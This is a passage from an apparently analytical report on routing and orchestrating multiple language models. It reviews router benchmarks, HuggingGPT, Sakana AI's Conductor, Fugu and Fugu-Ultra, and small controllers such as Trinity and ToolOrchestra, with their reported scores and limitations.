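Shihab and colleagues distinguish three gains over the best single model. The oracle's gain is the largest, followed by the gain an ideal router could get from the text of the question alone, and then, usually, the gain of an actual router. The oracle's and the actual router's gains can be measured, but the ideal router's usually can't, because an actual router's failure to find a pattern doesn't prove that there is none.

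Shihab and colleagues compared each router with the best single model for each dataset, which is a harder standard than a single model used for every dataset. On the ARC Challenge, the best router gained 1.4 of the 9.7 points that separated the best model from the oracle. It gained 2.6 of 28.0 on HellaSwag, 1.5 of 20.0 on GSM8K and 2.3 of 30.7 on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. The samples were small, at 200 to 300 questions per dataset. After allowing for having tried 11 policies, Shihab and colleagues couldn't rule out a true gain of zero on any of the four datasets.

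### How much of the gap is specialisation?

Even if the oracle's lead is partly luck, some models are better at some kinds of work. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tried to measure how much of the gap comes from differences a simple rule could use. He gave 14 models, closed and open, 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. The questions tested knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, extracting data, calling tools, recognising when no tool fits, and coding.

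He ran everything twice with the same settings and randomness set to zero, but 5.37% of the 4,116 scores still changed between runs. He therefore counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. By that rule, the best single model, Claude Opus 5, answered 245 questions correctly and the oracle 274, a gap of 29. Assigning one fixed model to each task type recovered 21 of the 29, and a person could write that router by hand as a table with seven rows. Also choosing the model by language recovered two more. A better router could gain at most the remaining six questions, about 2% of the set, which is less than the share of scores that changed between identical runs.

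Lee presents the study as a pilot, and its design favours the table. He chose the best model for each type on the same questions he then used to score the choice. Each type's questions also came from a single dataset, so "coding" here means one particular set of coding problems. The best single model depended on the scoring rule, with five different models coming first across ten reasonable rules.

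The share is much lower in LLMRouterBench. Choosing the best model for each dataset recovers 5.1 of the 23.6 points between Qwen3-8B and the oracle, or 22%. For the 13 larger models it recovers 3.2 of 19.7, or 16%. One likely reason is that Lee's questions were easier. His best model answered 83% of them correctly, which leaves less room for luck and for mistakes that nobody can predict. The three results are much closer in points of accuracy, with gains of 7.1 for Lee's table and 5.1 and 3.2 in LLMRouterBench. Knowing the kind of task seems to add about three to seven points over the best general model in the pool. Existing routers gain little beyond this, and in the small open pool they get about three-quarters of it.

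The rest of the gap comes mostly from questions that few models can answer. Questions that at most three of nine models answered correctly made up 14% of one of Lu and colleagues' benchmarks but accounted for 65% of the gap between routers and the oracle. On these questions, routers still tended to choose the models with the best overall record, having learned little about which model is strong on a particular question. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in the small open pool. When at most three of the 20 models were right, The Avengers picked one of them 24.6% of the time, compared with at most 15% by chance.

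More training data doesn't solve this. Lu and colleagues increased the number of training questions more than tenfold, to 302,371, used larger encoders and trained the encoders along with the rest of the router. Together these changes improved eight routers by 1.24 points on average. They suggest that a router may need to use the beginning of a model's answer to make its choice. This would make it more like the cascades described in the first section, and would take more computation because several models would have to start answering each question.

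When only one or two models answer a question correctly, they may be real specialists or they may have guessed. A grid of right and wrong answers looks the same in both cases, so it is still unknown how much real specialisation there is beyond task type. Lee's figures suggest that there is little among strong general models, but the studies don't show how much there is in a pool of small models.

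### What a router adds to small open models

Tiered-release rules could do little to keep routers themselves out of circulation. The Avengers' method needs an encoder, a table of past scores and a few lines of arithmetic, and its code is public. The models in the pool determine what someone can build with it.

With the 20 small open models in LLMRouterBench, a good router scores about four points higher than the best single model. The benchmark also tested GPT-5 on four of the same datasets, so the routers can be compared with it directly on those datasets.

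| Dataset | Best small model for the dataset (%) | Small models with The Avengers' router (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 78.89 | 71.11 | 87.78 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.57 | 65.17 | 85.68 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 71.27 | 70.00 | 88.49 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.33 | 59.33 | 84.33 |

The AIME test used only 18 problems at a time, and GPT-5 answered a larger sample of MMLU-Pro, so differences of a few points mean little. But the gap to GPT-5 is 17 to 25 points, and even choosing the best small model for each dataset in hindsight would not close it on any of the four. Routing in this pool doesn't make up for the models' small size. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and both closed models and small open ones have improved since.

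In this pool, a newer general model was usually a better choice than a specialist of the same size, even in the specialist's own field. UltraMedical, which is Llama 3.1 8B with further medical training, answered 68.5% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and 81.6% for DeepSeek's general reasoning model of the same size. On FinQA, a test of financial reasoning, Fin-R1 scored 68.7% and Qwen3-8B scored 74.5%. The coding model Qwen2.5-Coder came first on MBPP, with 76.0%, but it solved 27.9% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 67.7% for Qwen3-8B.

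These results come from pools where general models compete with specialists, and they would differ for a pool of strictly narrow models. A translation model would fail nearly every mathematics question, so even the best single model would have a low average score, and a crude router would far outscore it. That gain would mostly restore the breadth that a single general model already has. The router would probably also work well, because routers easily learn coarse distinctions such as translation versus mathematics. The quality of the whole system would then depend on how good each specialist was in its own field.

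In these results, routing over open models alone comes closest to a closed general model when the open models are large. Eight of the 13 models in LLMRouterBench's second pool are open-weight, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The best of them, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 57.9% on the ten datasets. Picking the best of the eight for each dataset in hindsight would average 64.0%, two points below GPT-5. That figure is calculated from the published scores, and an actual router would probably score somewhat lower. All eight are large general models, so a rule that opened only narrow models would have kept them closed.

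## How does a controller split a task among several models?

To produce both the translation and the chart in the X-ray example, a controller has to divide the task sensibly, give each part to a suitable model, and pass each model the earlier results it needs. In the first widely known system of this kind, a general chat model made these decisions by following written instructions. Newer controllers learn to make them by trial and error.

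### HuggingGPT plans with a chat model

Chat models in early 2023 mostly handled text, while Hugging Face hosted many models that each did one job with images or sound. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as the controller for those models. Each hosted model comes with a written description that ChatGPT can read, so developers could add a model without changing the rest of the system.

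Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a boy and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose, with a spoken description. HuggingGPT handles this request in four stages.

In the planning stage, ChatGPT receives the request, a list of the task types it may use and a few example requests with correct plans. It returns a list of six tasks: detect the pose, generate the new picture, classify the picture, detect the objects in it, write a caption and turn the text into speech. Each entry gives the task's type, its number, the numbers of the tasks it depends on and its inputs. The picture generator needs the pose that the first task will detect, so its entry holds a placeholder that points to that task.

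The next stage is choosing a model for each task. The software filters the Hugging Face models to those labelled with that task type, ranks them by downloads and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. ChatGPT picks one and gives a reason. HuggingGPT relies on developers' descriptions of their models and on popularity, which Shen and colleagues treat as a rough sign of quality, whereas the routers in the previous section used records of past answers.

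The software then runs the chosen models, in parallel when their tasks don't depend on one another, and replaces each placeholder with the real result once it is available. Finally, ChatGPT receives the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, such as boxes around objects with a probability for each, and writes a reply.

Shen and colleagues mainly tested the planning, and checked only whether the controller listed the right types of task. On requests that needed a single task, GPT-3.5 chose the right type 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Vicuna-7b and 6% for Alpaca-7b, two small open chat models. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, which wrote the reference answers. People wrote the reference plans for a separate set of 46 complex requests. GPT-4 matched 41% of the plans that formed a simple chain and 58% of those with branches. GPT-3.5 matched 18% and 21%, and neither open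 model did better than about 10%.

Experts also judged how HuggingGPT handled 130 requests from start to finish. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, they passed 91% of the plans and 94% of the model choices, but the system fulfilled 63% of the requests. With Vicuna-13b, they passed 79% of the plans, and the system fulfilled 16% of the requests. Many requests evidently failed after an acceptable plan. The tests didn't compare HuggingGPT with a different kind of assistant, only one controller with another, so they don't show how much dividing the work among models helped.

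HuggingGPT drew on the kind of models that a tiered-release rule might leave open, including an image classifier from Google, an object detector from Facebook and a captioning model. Each did one job and was free to download. But OpenAI's closed general models wrote the plans, chose which models to use and composed the replies. When open chat models replaced them, the success rate fell to a quarter of its former level or less.

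### The Conductor learns from its own plans

HuggingGPT used ChatGPT as its controller and did not adjust it after a bad plan. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained a controller on the results of its own plans. Most of them work at Sakana AI, a Japanese company that now sells a system based on the method.

The Conductor is a language model with 7 billion parameters, based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5. Its pool held three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and three open ones with about 30 billion parameters each, one of which it could call in two modes. For each question, the Conductor writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step has a subtask in plain language, the number of the model that should do it, and an access list of the earlier results that model may read. The answer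 from the last step goes to the user.

One of the published examples asks how much more Pam pays than Susan for theatre tickets that cost $20 each at full price. Susan buys four with a 25% discount and Pam buys five with a 30% discount. The Conductor wrote this workflow:

| Step | Model | Subtask | Earlier results it may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 | Work out the cost of four tickets at 25% off | None |
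| 2 | Model 2 | Work out the cost of five tickets at 30% off | None |
| 3 | Model 3 | Find the difference between the two costs | All |

The first two steps give $60 and $70, and the third gives $10. The first two instructions don't repeat the ticket price, so the models that receive them also need to see the original question. For programming problems, the Conductor often writes a chain instead, in which one model plans an algorithm and another turns the plan into code. For a question about a short newspaper story, it called only one model.

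In the X-ray example, a final step with access to everything could catch the misplaced decimal by comparing the chart with the original report, as long as the model doing it reads Portuguese.

In the main version, a step can read either all of the earlier results or none. Nielsen and colleagues also tried letting the Conductor pick individual results for each step to read. Programming scores fell by three percentage points and the other scores hardly changed, so they kept the simpler rule.

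### The reward

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning, in which it tried many workflows and a program adjusted its parameters to make the successful ones more likely. A workflow earned 0 if the software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. Nobody graded how the Conductor divided the task or told it which model was strong at what. It saw only a number for each model, so it couldn't rely on their names.

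For each question the Conductor wrote 64 workflows, and the training method compared each reward r with the others in the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes workflows similar to a given one more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. Suppose 16 of the 64 workflows give the right answer and the rest run but give a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each successful workflow gets A ≈ 1.73 and each unsuccessful one gets A ≈ −0.58. If all 64 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the controller learns nothing from the question.

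The Conductor's training set had 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and practical reasoning. Training took 200 rounds of four questions each and used 51,200 workflows in total. The Conductor itself needed only two H100 chips, and most of the expense would have been calls to the models in the pool.

Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but rarely had one model check another's work. Later it used planners and checkers and wrote longer workflows for harder problems, typically two steps for general-knowledge questions and three or four for programming. On LiveCodeBench it settled on having Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code, which worked much better than having GPT-5 plan. In some programming tasks GPT-5 repeatedly broke the answer-formatting rules, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, did better as the final checker.

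### Where the Conductor's gain comes from

With generous limits on how long each model could reason, the Conductor scored higher than every model in its pool on all seven tests. It averaged 77.3%, against 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model. Nielsen and colleagues also ran the Conductor on three of the tests with GPT-5 doing every step, which helps separate the benefit of planning from that of having different models. The third row below is calculated from their scores.

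| System | AIME 2025 (%) | BigCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 | 68.6 |
| Conductor, with GPT-5 in every step | 93.3 | 33.5 | 82.6 | 69.8 |
| Best single model for each test, in hindsight | 90.8 | 37.5 | 84.8 | 71.0 |
| Conductor, with the full pool | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 | 72.9 |

Planning alone added 1.2 points to GPT-5's average, and the full pool of models added another 3.1. However, using the best model for each test would have gained 2.4 of those 4.3 points, so the Conductor's advantage over choosing a model by type of task is about 1.9 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gain there amounts to less than one problem.

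The wording of the subtasks mattered mainly for programming. Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor to choose the models and access lists but give every model the same instruction, to solve the user's question. The LiveCodeBench score fell from 64.3% to 58.6%, while the mathematics, general-knowledge and reasoning scores each fell by less than a point. Programming problems have many constraints on input, output and running time, so specific instructions can help more there.

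The gain was larger under tighter limits, when each model could write at most 4,096 tokens and do almost no reasoning before answering. On the same three tests, the Conductor averaged 61.9%, against 52.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model. Dividing a problem into several steps probably restores some of the reasoning that the limits removed, so a controller's benefit may shrink as single models learn to reason for longer.

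Like HuggingGPT, a Conductor writes the whole workflow before any model starts, so it can't react to a bad intermediate result. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that receives the final answer and may write a second workflow. Under the tight limits, this raised the BigCodeBench score from 37.8% to 40.0%, a gain of about three problems out of 148.

### Fugu-Ultra and orchestration collapse

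Sakana AI released two commercial systems, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, in June 2026. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu-Ultra as a larger-scale Conductor. Fugu-Ultra uses the same three-part steps, five-step limit and reward as Conductor, with a stronger pool of models that includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

Fugu-Ultra also handles work that the original Conductor did not, such as repairing a software project. A model doing this work runs commands, reads the results and edits files, perhaps over hundreds of turns. Any model in the workflow may run commands, so the system has to record which model issued each one and return the result to that model.

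Sakana AI found that having the models share one record of everything that has happened can cause a problem it calls orchestration collapse. The first model to work on the project opens certain files and forms a theory about the fault. If the next model reads all of that, it tends to continue along the same path, and the system pays for a second model that adds little.

Within a Fugu-Ultra workflow, each model sees only its own commands and their results, plus any work by other models that the access list permits. If the models were also separated across workflows, each would have to rediscover how the project is organised. So when the user sends another request and Fugu-Ultra writes a new workflow, the models can read the commands from earlier workflows. Sakana AI supports these rules with reasoning and examples, but the passage describing them includes no comparison with a system that shares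 everything.

In one example from SWE-Bench Pro, validation failed when a user of Teleport, an open-source program for secure access to servers, added another device for one-time passwords. Claude Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server's code into the password library and got stuck. The controller, Fugu-Ultra, then asked GPT-5.5 to examine the problem afresh. GPT-5.5 found that two parts of the user's own program were reading the input at the same time, and that the server error was only a symptom. Opus 4.8 used this finding to write the fix. If GPT-5.5 had started from Opus's theory, it might have kept looking at the server.

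Fugu-Ultra also has models work separately on questions of fact. For a question in Humanity's Last Exam about the computer game Heroes of Might and Magic III, it had Gemini and GPT-5.5 answer independently and a second Gemini call combine the results. Gemini had a character's defence value wrong and GPT-5.5 had misapplied a rule, but the second Gemini call used the correct parts of each to produce a correct answer. For a question in advanced geometry, Fugu-Ultra had GPT-5.5 combine the answers from Gemini and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 recalculated the one number on which they disagreed. Fugu-Ultra can therefore change which model acts as the aggregator, whereas many earlier systems always use the same one.

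These cases show how the method can help, but they are selected successes, and they don't show how often the models mislead one another.

### Fugu picks one model per turn

The faster system, Fugu, chooses a model without writing subtasks. It builds on Trinity, another Sakana AI controller, but no longer assigns each model a role. A language model processes the request, and a small added component converts the language model's internal representation into a score for each model in the pool. Fugu then calls the chosen model. Because the language model doesn't generate text, the choice adds little delay.

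By the definitions used here, Fugu is a router. Sakana AI first ran every model in the pool several times on a large set of questions and averaged each model's scores. Fugu then learned to match these target probabilities:

p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ / τ),

where r̄ⱼ is model j's average score on the question and τ sets how strongly the targets favour the best model. With τ at 0.1, models that average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 get targets of about 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%. Two good models both keep a fair share.

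Sakana AI then used an evolutionary method to train Fugu on complete coding tasks. A program makes many slightly altered copies of Fugu's adjustable parameters, tests each copy on these tasks, and combines the most successful copies into the next version. The reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. This stage can reveal weaknesses, such as a model that reasons well but uses tools poorly.

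Fugu chooses a model again at every turn, so a long task can still pass between models. In one command-line task from Terminal Bench, GPT-5.5 fetched two versions of a program and tried to merge them. When the merge failed, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8, which resolved the conflict and found the right solution. Fugu can divide a task this way, but it never writes a plan or gives a model a narrower job.

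### Sakana AI's results

Sakana AI compared both systems with the three named models on eleven tests.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
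| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (reading charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking (customer-service dialogue) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
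| MRCRv2 (finding passages in long text) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best single model on seven tests, tied it on one and trailed it on three. Its largest leads, about four to five points, were on SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal Bench and LiveCodeBench, where one model can check or repair another's work. On Humanity's Last Exam it led by 0.2 points, or about five questions out of 2,500. On MRCRv2, which tests finding particular passages in a very long text, it trailed GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points. Dividing that task probably helps little when one model can already read the whole text and find the passages.

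Fugu-Ultra averaged 74.4 over the eleven tests, compared with 70.5 for GPT-5.5, the best of the three models overall. Choosing the best of the three for each test in hindsight would have given an average of 72.8. As with the Conductor, a person could get more than half of the gain by matching the model to the type of task. The other 1.5 points or so come from everything else the controller does.

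Fugu's results vary more. On SWE-Bench Pro it trailed Opus 4.8 by ten points and scored about the same as GPT-5.5, so a user fixing software would have done better by always calling Opus. It also did worse than the best single model on MRCRv2, Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench Pro, but it ranked first of the five on SciCode, τ³ Banking and Long Context Reasoning. Its overall average was 71.9.

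Most of the single models' scores came from their developers or from public leaderboards, so many of these comparisons mix different test conditions. For LiveCodeBench, Sakana AI fixed a fault in the marking program that made some valid solutions fail, and took the other models' scores from the ranking firm Vals AI. Part of the 4.7-point lead could come from that fix. On LiveCodeBench Pro, where the company ran the other models itself, the lead was 2.4 points. SWE-Bench Pro also has broken tasks, as discussed in the first section.

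Fugu-Ultra had only a tiny advantage over the best single model in a research task that Sakana AI ran under identical conditions. Each system had about 14 hours to improve the training of a small language model, in 123 experiments, and the company repeated the whole trial three times. Fugu-Ultra's average final error was 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model, and results varied by more than that between repeated trials. Fugu-Ultra had a much larger lead on another task, writing a program to recover the reading order of characters scattered across old Japanese letters. It scored 0.776 against 0.642 for the best single model, but there were only 25 pages.

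### Independent tests and newer versions

Independent tests could settle some of these doubts, but two commentaries, neither of them authoritative, reported none. An article on DEV Community (2026), a site for programmers, said that no third party had rerun the tests by 22 June 2026. Build Fast with AI's *fugu ultra review*, published later, also found no independent confirmation. According to the review, the lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro was narrow enough that the software around the model could explain part of it.

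Sakana AI's launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, ranks Fugu-Ultra alongside two models outside its pool, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, and presents it as a way to avoid the risk of export controls. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, Build Fast with AI gives Fable 5 a score of 80.3%, compared with 73.7% for Fugu-Ultra.

The June scores also come from an earlier version of the product. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version and claims better results than Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks. The company had added newer frontier models to the pool, so the gains don't show how much the controller itself improved. The product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, now lists Fugu-Ultra 2.0 and a separate system for cybersecurity.

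### General models in the pool

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 are closed general models, and each can attempt all eleven tests alone. When Fugu-Ultra has one of them plan and another check, it uses modest differences in strength between models that already have broad abilities. Its results are evidence that combining such models helps, but they don't show that a controller can build that breadth out of narrow open models. A translation specialist couldn't have re-examined the Teleport fault from scratch or judged two conflicting answers about a computer game.

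Sakana AI lets customers exclude particular models from Fugu's pool, and promised in its launch post to add open models. Results from a pool of only open models would better indicate what tiered release would allow. Nielsen and colleagues tested the Conductor this way. After extra training with randomly chosen pools, and limited to its open models, it scored almost 10% higher than Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison favours the Conductor, because the tight limits switched off Claude's reasoning entirely. The open models in that pool, from the Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, are also general chat and reasoning models, not specialists.

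## Must the controller itself be a general model?

Every controller described so far, from ChatGPT in HuggingGPT to the Conductor, is a broadly trained language model. If a controller must be one, an assembly of narrow open models needs at least one general model. Leventov expected this to be a language model with little specialist knowledge. Several teams have since built small controllers that help indicate how much knowledge a controller needs.

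### Five jobs

A controller can do up to five jobs, and each needs a different kind of understanding.

| Job | In the X-ray request | What the job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a model | Send the Portuguese text to the translation model | Recognising the kind of request, without being able to answer it |
| Splitting the task | See that the chart needs the translated widths and dates first | Enough grasp of each field to see the parts and their order |
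| Writing instructions | Tell the coding model that the widths are in centimetres | Knowing what the other model can't see or may get wrong |
| Judging results | Notice that a shadow 12 cm wide is implausible | Real knowledge of the field, unless a program can check the answer |
| Combining results | Put the translation and the chart into one consistent reply | Reading every kind of output and writing for the user |

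Of the controller's jobs, judging the models' answers requires the deepest knowledge. A controller can get by with less of it in programming, where it can run the code. Translations have no such test, so a controller that can't read Portuguese has to trust the translation model or ask a second one. The other jobs need breadth more than depth. An assistant that accepts requests in any field needs some part that can recognise them all, even if that part can't answer them.

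The five jobs can be split among components. HuggingGPT used ChatGPT for nearly everything, while some later systems give the controller only the first job.

### Rules, retrievers and classifiers

A router can pick a model without being able to write text. The Avengers' router does this with an encoder and a table of past scores. But such a router can output only its choice of model, so it can't give the coding model instructions, such as which units to use, or check an answer for missing parts. The Avengers' encoder also learned which questions are alike from a wide range of text, so even this design relies on some broad training.

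Software that chooses among thousands of tools often starts with a retriever, which ranks tools by how closely their descriptions match the request. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, point out that this ranking doesn't identify which tools the task needs. For example, if a user asks for a restaurant table near their hotel, the request closely matches a restaurant-booking tool, but the system first has to look up the hotel reservation, which the user never mentioned. Developers have used closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT to break up the request and search for each part. Zhou and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B to do this. On ToolBench, a test of tool use, the trained model beat Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters. It also worked with other retrievers and with tools from other fields.

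Hand-written rules can do much of the controller's work once a model has read the request. *Training-Free Multimodal Large Language Model Orchestration* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for speech, images and video built entirely from open-weight models. Ordinary software detects speech, sends it to a small speech-recognition model for transcription, and gives each image or clip an identifier. The controller, Qwen2.5-14B, receives the text and identifiers but not the images or clips. It can respond only with codes from a list of eight, such as one that calls a vision model and one that stops the output. The software rejects anything else, calls the model assigned to each code, and reuses an earlier description if the same image comes up again. A language model then writes the reply from the collected text.

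The rules handle the dispatching, while language models still interpret the request and write the answer. Without any extra training, the controller gave a valid sequence of codes 99.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a version trained on 7,500 examples. A sequence counted as valid if the software could read it, even if the controller had chosen the wrong model. Xie and colleagues say that replacing the controller barely changed accuracy, but they give no figures.

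The vision models in this pool are general Qwen models that also handle requests for mathematics and for reading text in images. The combined system performed about as well as the largest of them, scoring 65.6% against 65.7% on Video-MME (questions about videos) and 69.4% against 68.2% on MMStar (questions about images). On WorldSense, which tests sound and pictures together, the system scored 44.1%, while Qwen2.5-Omni, a single 7-billion-parameter model trained on both, scored 45.4%.

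### Trinity leaves most of the work to the pool

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an even smaller language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, to choose among the same seven options as the Conductor. Three of these are closed models.

At each turn, this coordinator reads the user's question and everything the pool has written so far. The system discards any text the coordinator writes. It keeps one internal vector h, a list of 1,024 numbers, and computes

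z = Wh,

where W is a grid of 10 × 1,024 trained numbers. Seven of the ten results are scores for the options in the pool, and three are scores for roles. The chosen model receives the question, the earlier work and a short standard instruction for its role. A Thinker plans the work or criticises what exists, a Worker carries out a step, and a Verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The process ends when a Verifier accepts an answer or after a fixed number of turns, normally five. For a problem about depreciation, for example, a Thinker broke the problem down, a Worker did the calculation and a Verifier checked the result.

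Training adjusts the 10,240 numbers in W and another 9,216 inside the language model. Xu and colleagues used an evolutionary search, similar to the one Sakana AI later used for Fugu. They estimated that teaching the coordinator from worked examples would have taken more than 80 billion calls, because it would have meant trying every possible sequence of models and roles.

In its first tests, Trinity averaged 70.4% across programming, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with each model limited to 4,096 tokens. The average fell to 66.0% when GPT-5 took every turn and the coordinator chose only the roles, and to 67.0% when the coordinator chose models but gave them no roles, so both choices helped.

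Trinity averaged 54.2% on AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond, which Xu and colleagues had not used in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, averaged 52.3%, and choosing the best model for each test in hindsight would have averaged 52.6%. On AIME, Trinity led Gemini by one problem out of 30.

With the token limit removed, Trinity scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 scored 83.8%, a difference of about four questions out of 175. Trinity needed several turns to reach that score. With only two turns it scored 82.3%, slightly worse than GPT-5 alone.

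Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, did worse than Trinity's coordinator when Xu and colleagues gave it written instructions to choose the models and roles itself. Its average on the first four tests was 53.8% in their table, which matches the four scores listed there, but 64.1% in their text. Both figures are well below Trinity's. The researchers found that Gemini struggled to keep track of the strengths and weaknesses of seven options, which Trinity's coordinator had learned through trial and error.

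Trinity's coordinator only picks models and assigns their roles. A Thinker splits the task, and other models write the solution and judge it. This works because every model in the pool can attempt any role. In the X-ray pool, no model could serve as the Thinker. If asked for a plan, the translation model would probably translate the request. So a controller as simple as Trinity's can leave planning and judging to the pool only if the pool includes a model broad enough to do them. In Trinity's pool, the models with that breadth were mostly the closed ones, and on programming questions the trained coordinator chose only the three closed models.

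### ToolOrchestra gives a small model all five jobs

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen3-8B to make Orchestrator-8B, a controller that plans and judges for itself. Unlike the Conductor, it decides one step at a time. In each of up to 50 turns, it reasons about the task so far, calls a tool or another model, and reads the result.

Its basic tools are web search, a search of local documents, a program that runs code, and functions for particular jobs, such as looking up a flight. It can also call specialist models for mathematics and code, as well as general models such as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. It is given a written description of each model, which Su and colleagues produced by running the model on ten training tasks and having another language model summarise how it did. Qwen3-32B, for instance, is described as strong in biology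 but prone to mistakes with exact chemical names. HuggingGPT, by contrast, used descriptions written by the models' developers.

Su and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a public collection of reasoning questions and about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten fields, including medicine, finance and travel. The reward for an attempt is

R = M · P if the attempt solves the task, and 0 if it does not.

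M lists how often the controller called each tool, whether it succeeded, how much it spent and how long it took, each scaled against other attempts at the same task. P is a list of weights for what the user cares about. In one example, the user has confidential data and wants to avoid outside services, so P gives full weight to local search and two open models and none to web search or OpenAI's o3. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices during training so that the controller wouldn't depend on one fixed set.

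They compared it with other language models that had the same tools and written instructions but no special training. The scores below are for the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The last column is an average over that test and two others.

| Controller | Basic tools only (%) | Basic tools and other models (%) | Calls to GPT-5 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 19.7 | 1.8 |
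| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 6.8 | 25.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 30.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0 | 32.8 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 6.2 |
| Orchestrator-8B (trained) | Not reported | 37.1 | 1.6 |

Orchestrator-8B scored two points higher than GPT-5 equipped with basic tools. Across this test and FRAMES, a set of questions that each require several Wikipedia articles, Orchestrator-8B cost about 9 cents and took 8 minutes per question, while GPT-5 cost about 30 cents and took 20 minutes.

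GPT-5 scored much lower as a controller than with basic tools, and lower than the 23.4% it scored with no tools. It mostly called the smaller GPT-5-mini, 5.6 times per task. The low score is weak evidence that capable models make bad controllers, because GPT-5 may have been saving money. In a pilot with the same prompt template, the instructions asked for the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 spent about 18 cents per question as a controller and 30 cents with basic tools.

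### What the score owes to GPT-5

Among the untrained controllers, those that called GPT-5 more often scored higher. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, rose from 4.7% to 30.6% mainly because it could hand questions to the far stronger GPT-5. It still scored 4.5 points lower than GPT-5 did when using basic tools itself.

Training added another 6.5 points while cutting the calls to GPT-5 by almost three-quarters. Su and colleagues did not report how the trained controller does with basic tools alone. Part of the gain could therefore come from Qwen3-8B getting better at answering questions, since many of its training tasks were ordinary reasoning problems. Although the trained controller had specialists available, it learned to call mostly general models. Of about 4.9 calls to other models per task, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini received 3.3, Qwen3-32B received 1.3, and the specialist mathematics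 and coding models together received 0.3.

A second experiment gives a better idea of how much the results depend on the strongest model. Su and colleagues replaced the models in the pool with ones not used in the controller's training, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemma-3-27B and several mathematics and coding models. The controller's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0%. For each pool, the table compares the controller with the strongest member that Su and colleagues also tested alone with basic tools. τ²-Bench tests customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies.

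| Test | GPT-5, basic tools (%) | Controller, pool with GPT-5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.1, basic tools (%) | Controller, pool with Claude Opus 4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.1 | 37.1 | 19.8 | 22.0 |
| FRAMES | 74.0 | 76.3 | 63.5 | 73.8 |
| τ²-Bench | 77.7 | 80.2 | 46.0 | 48.8 |

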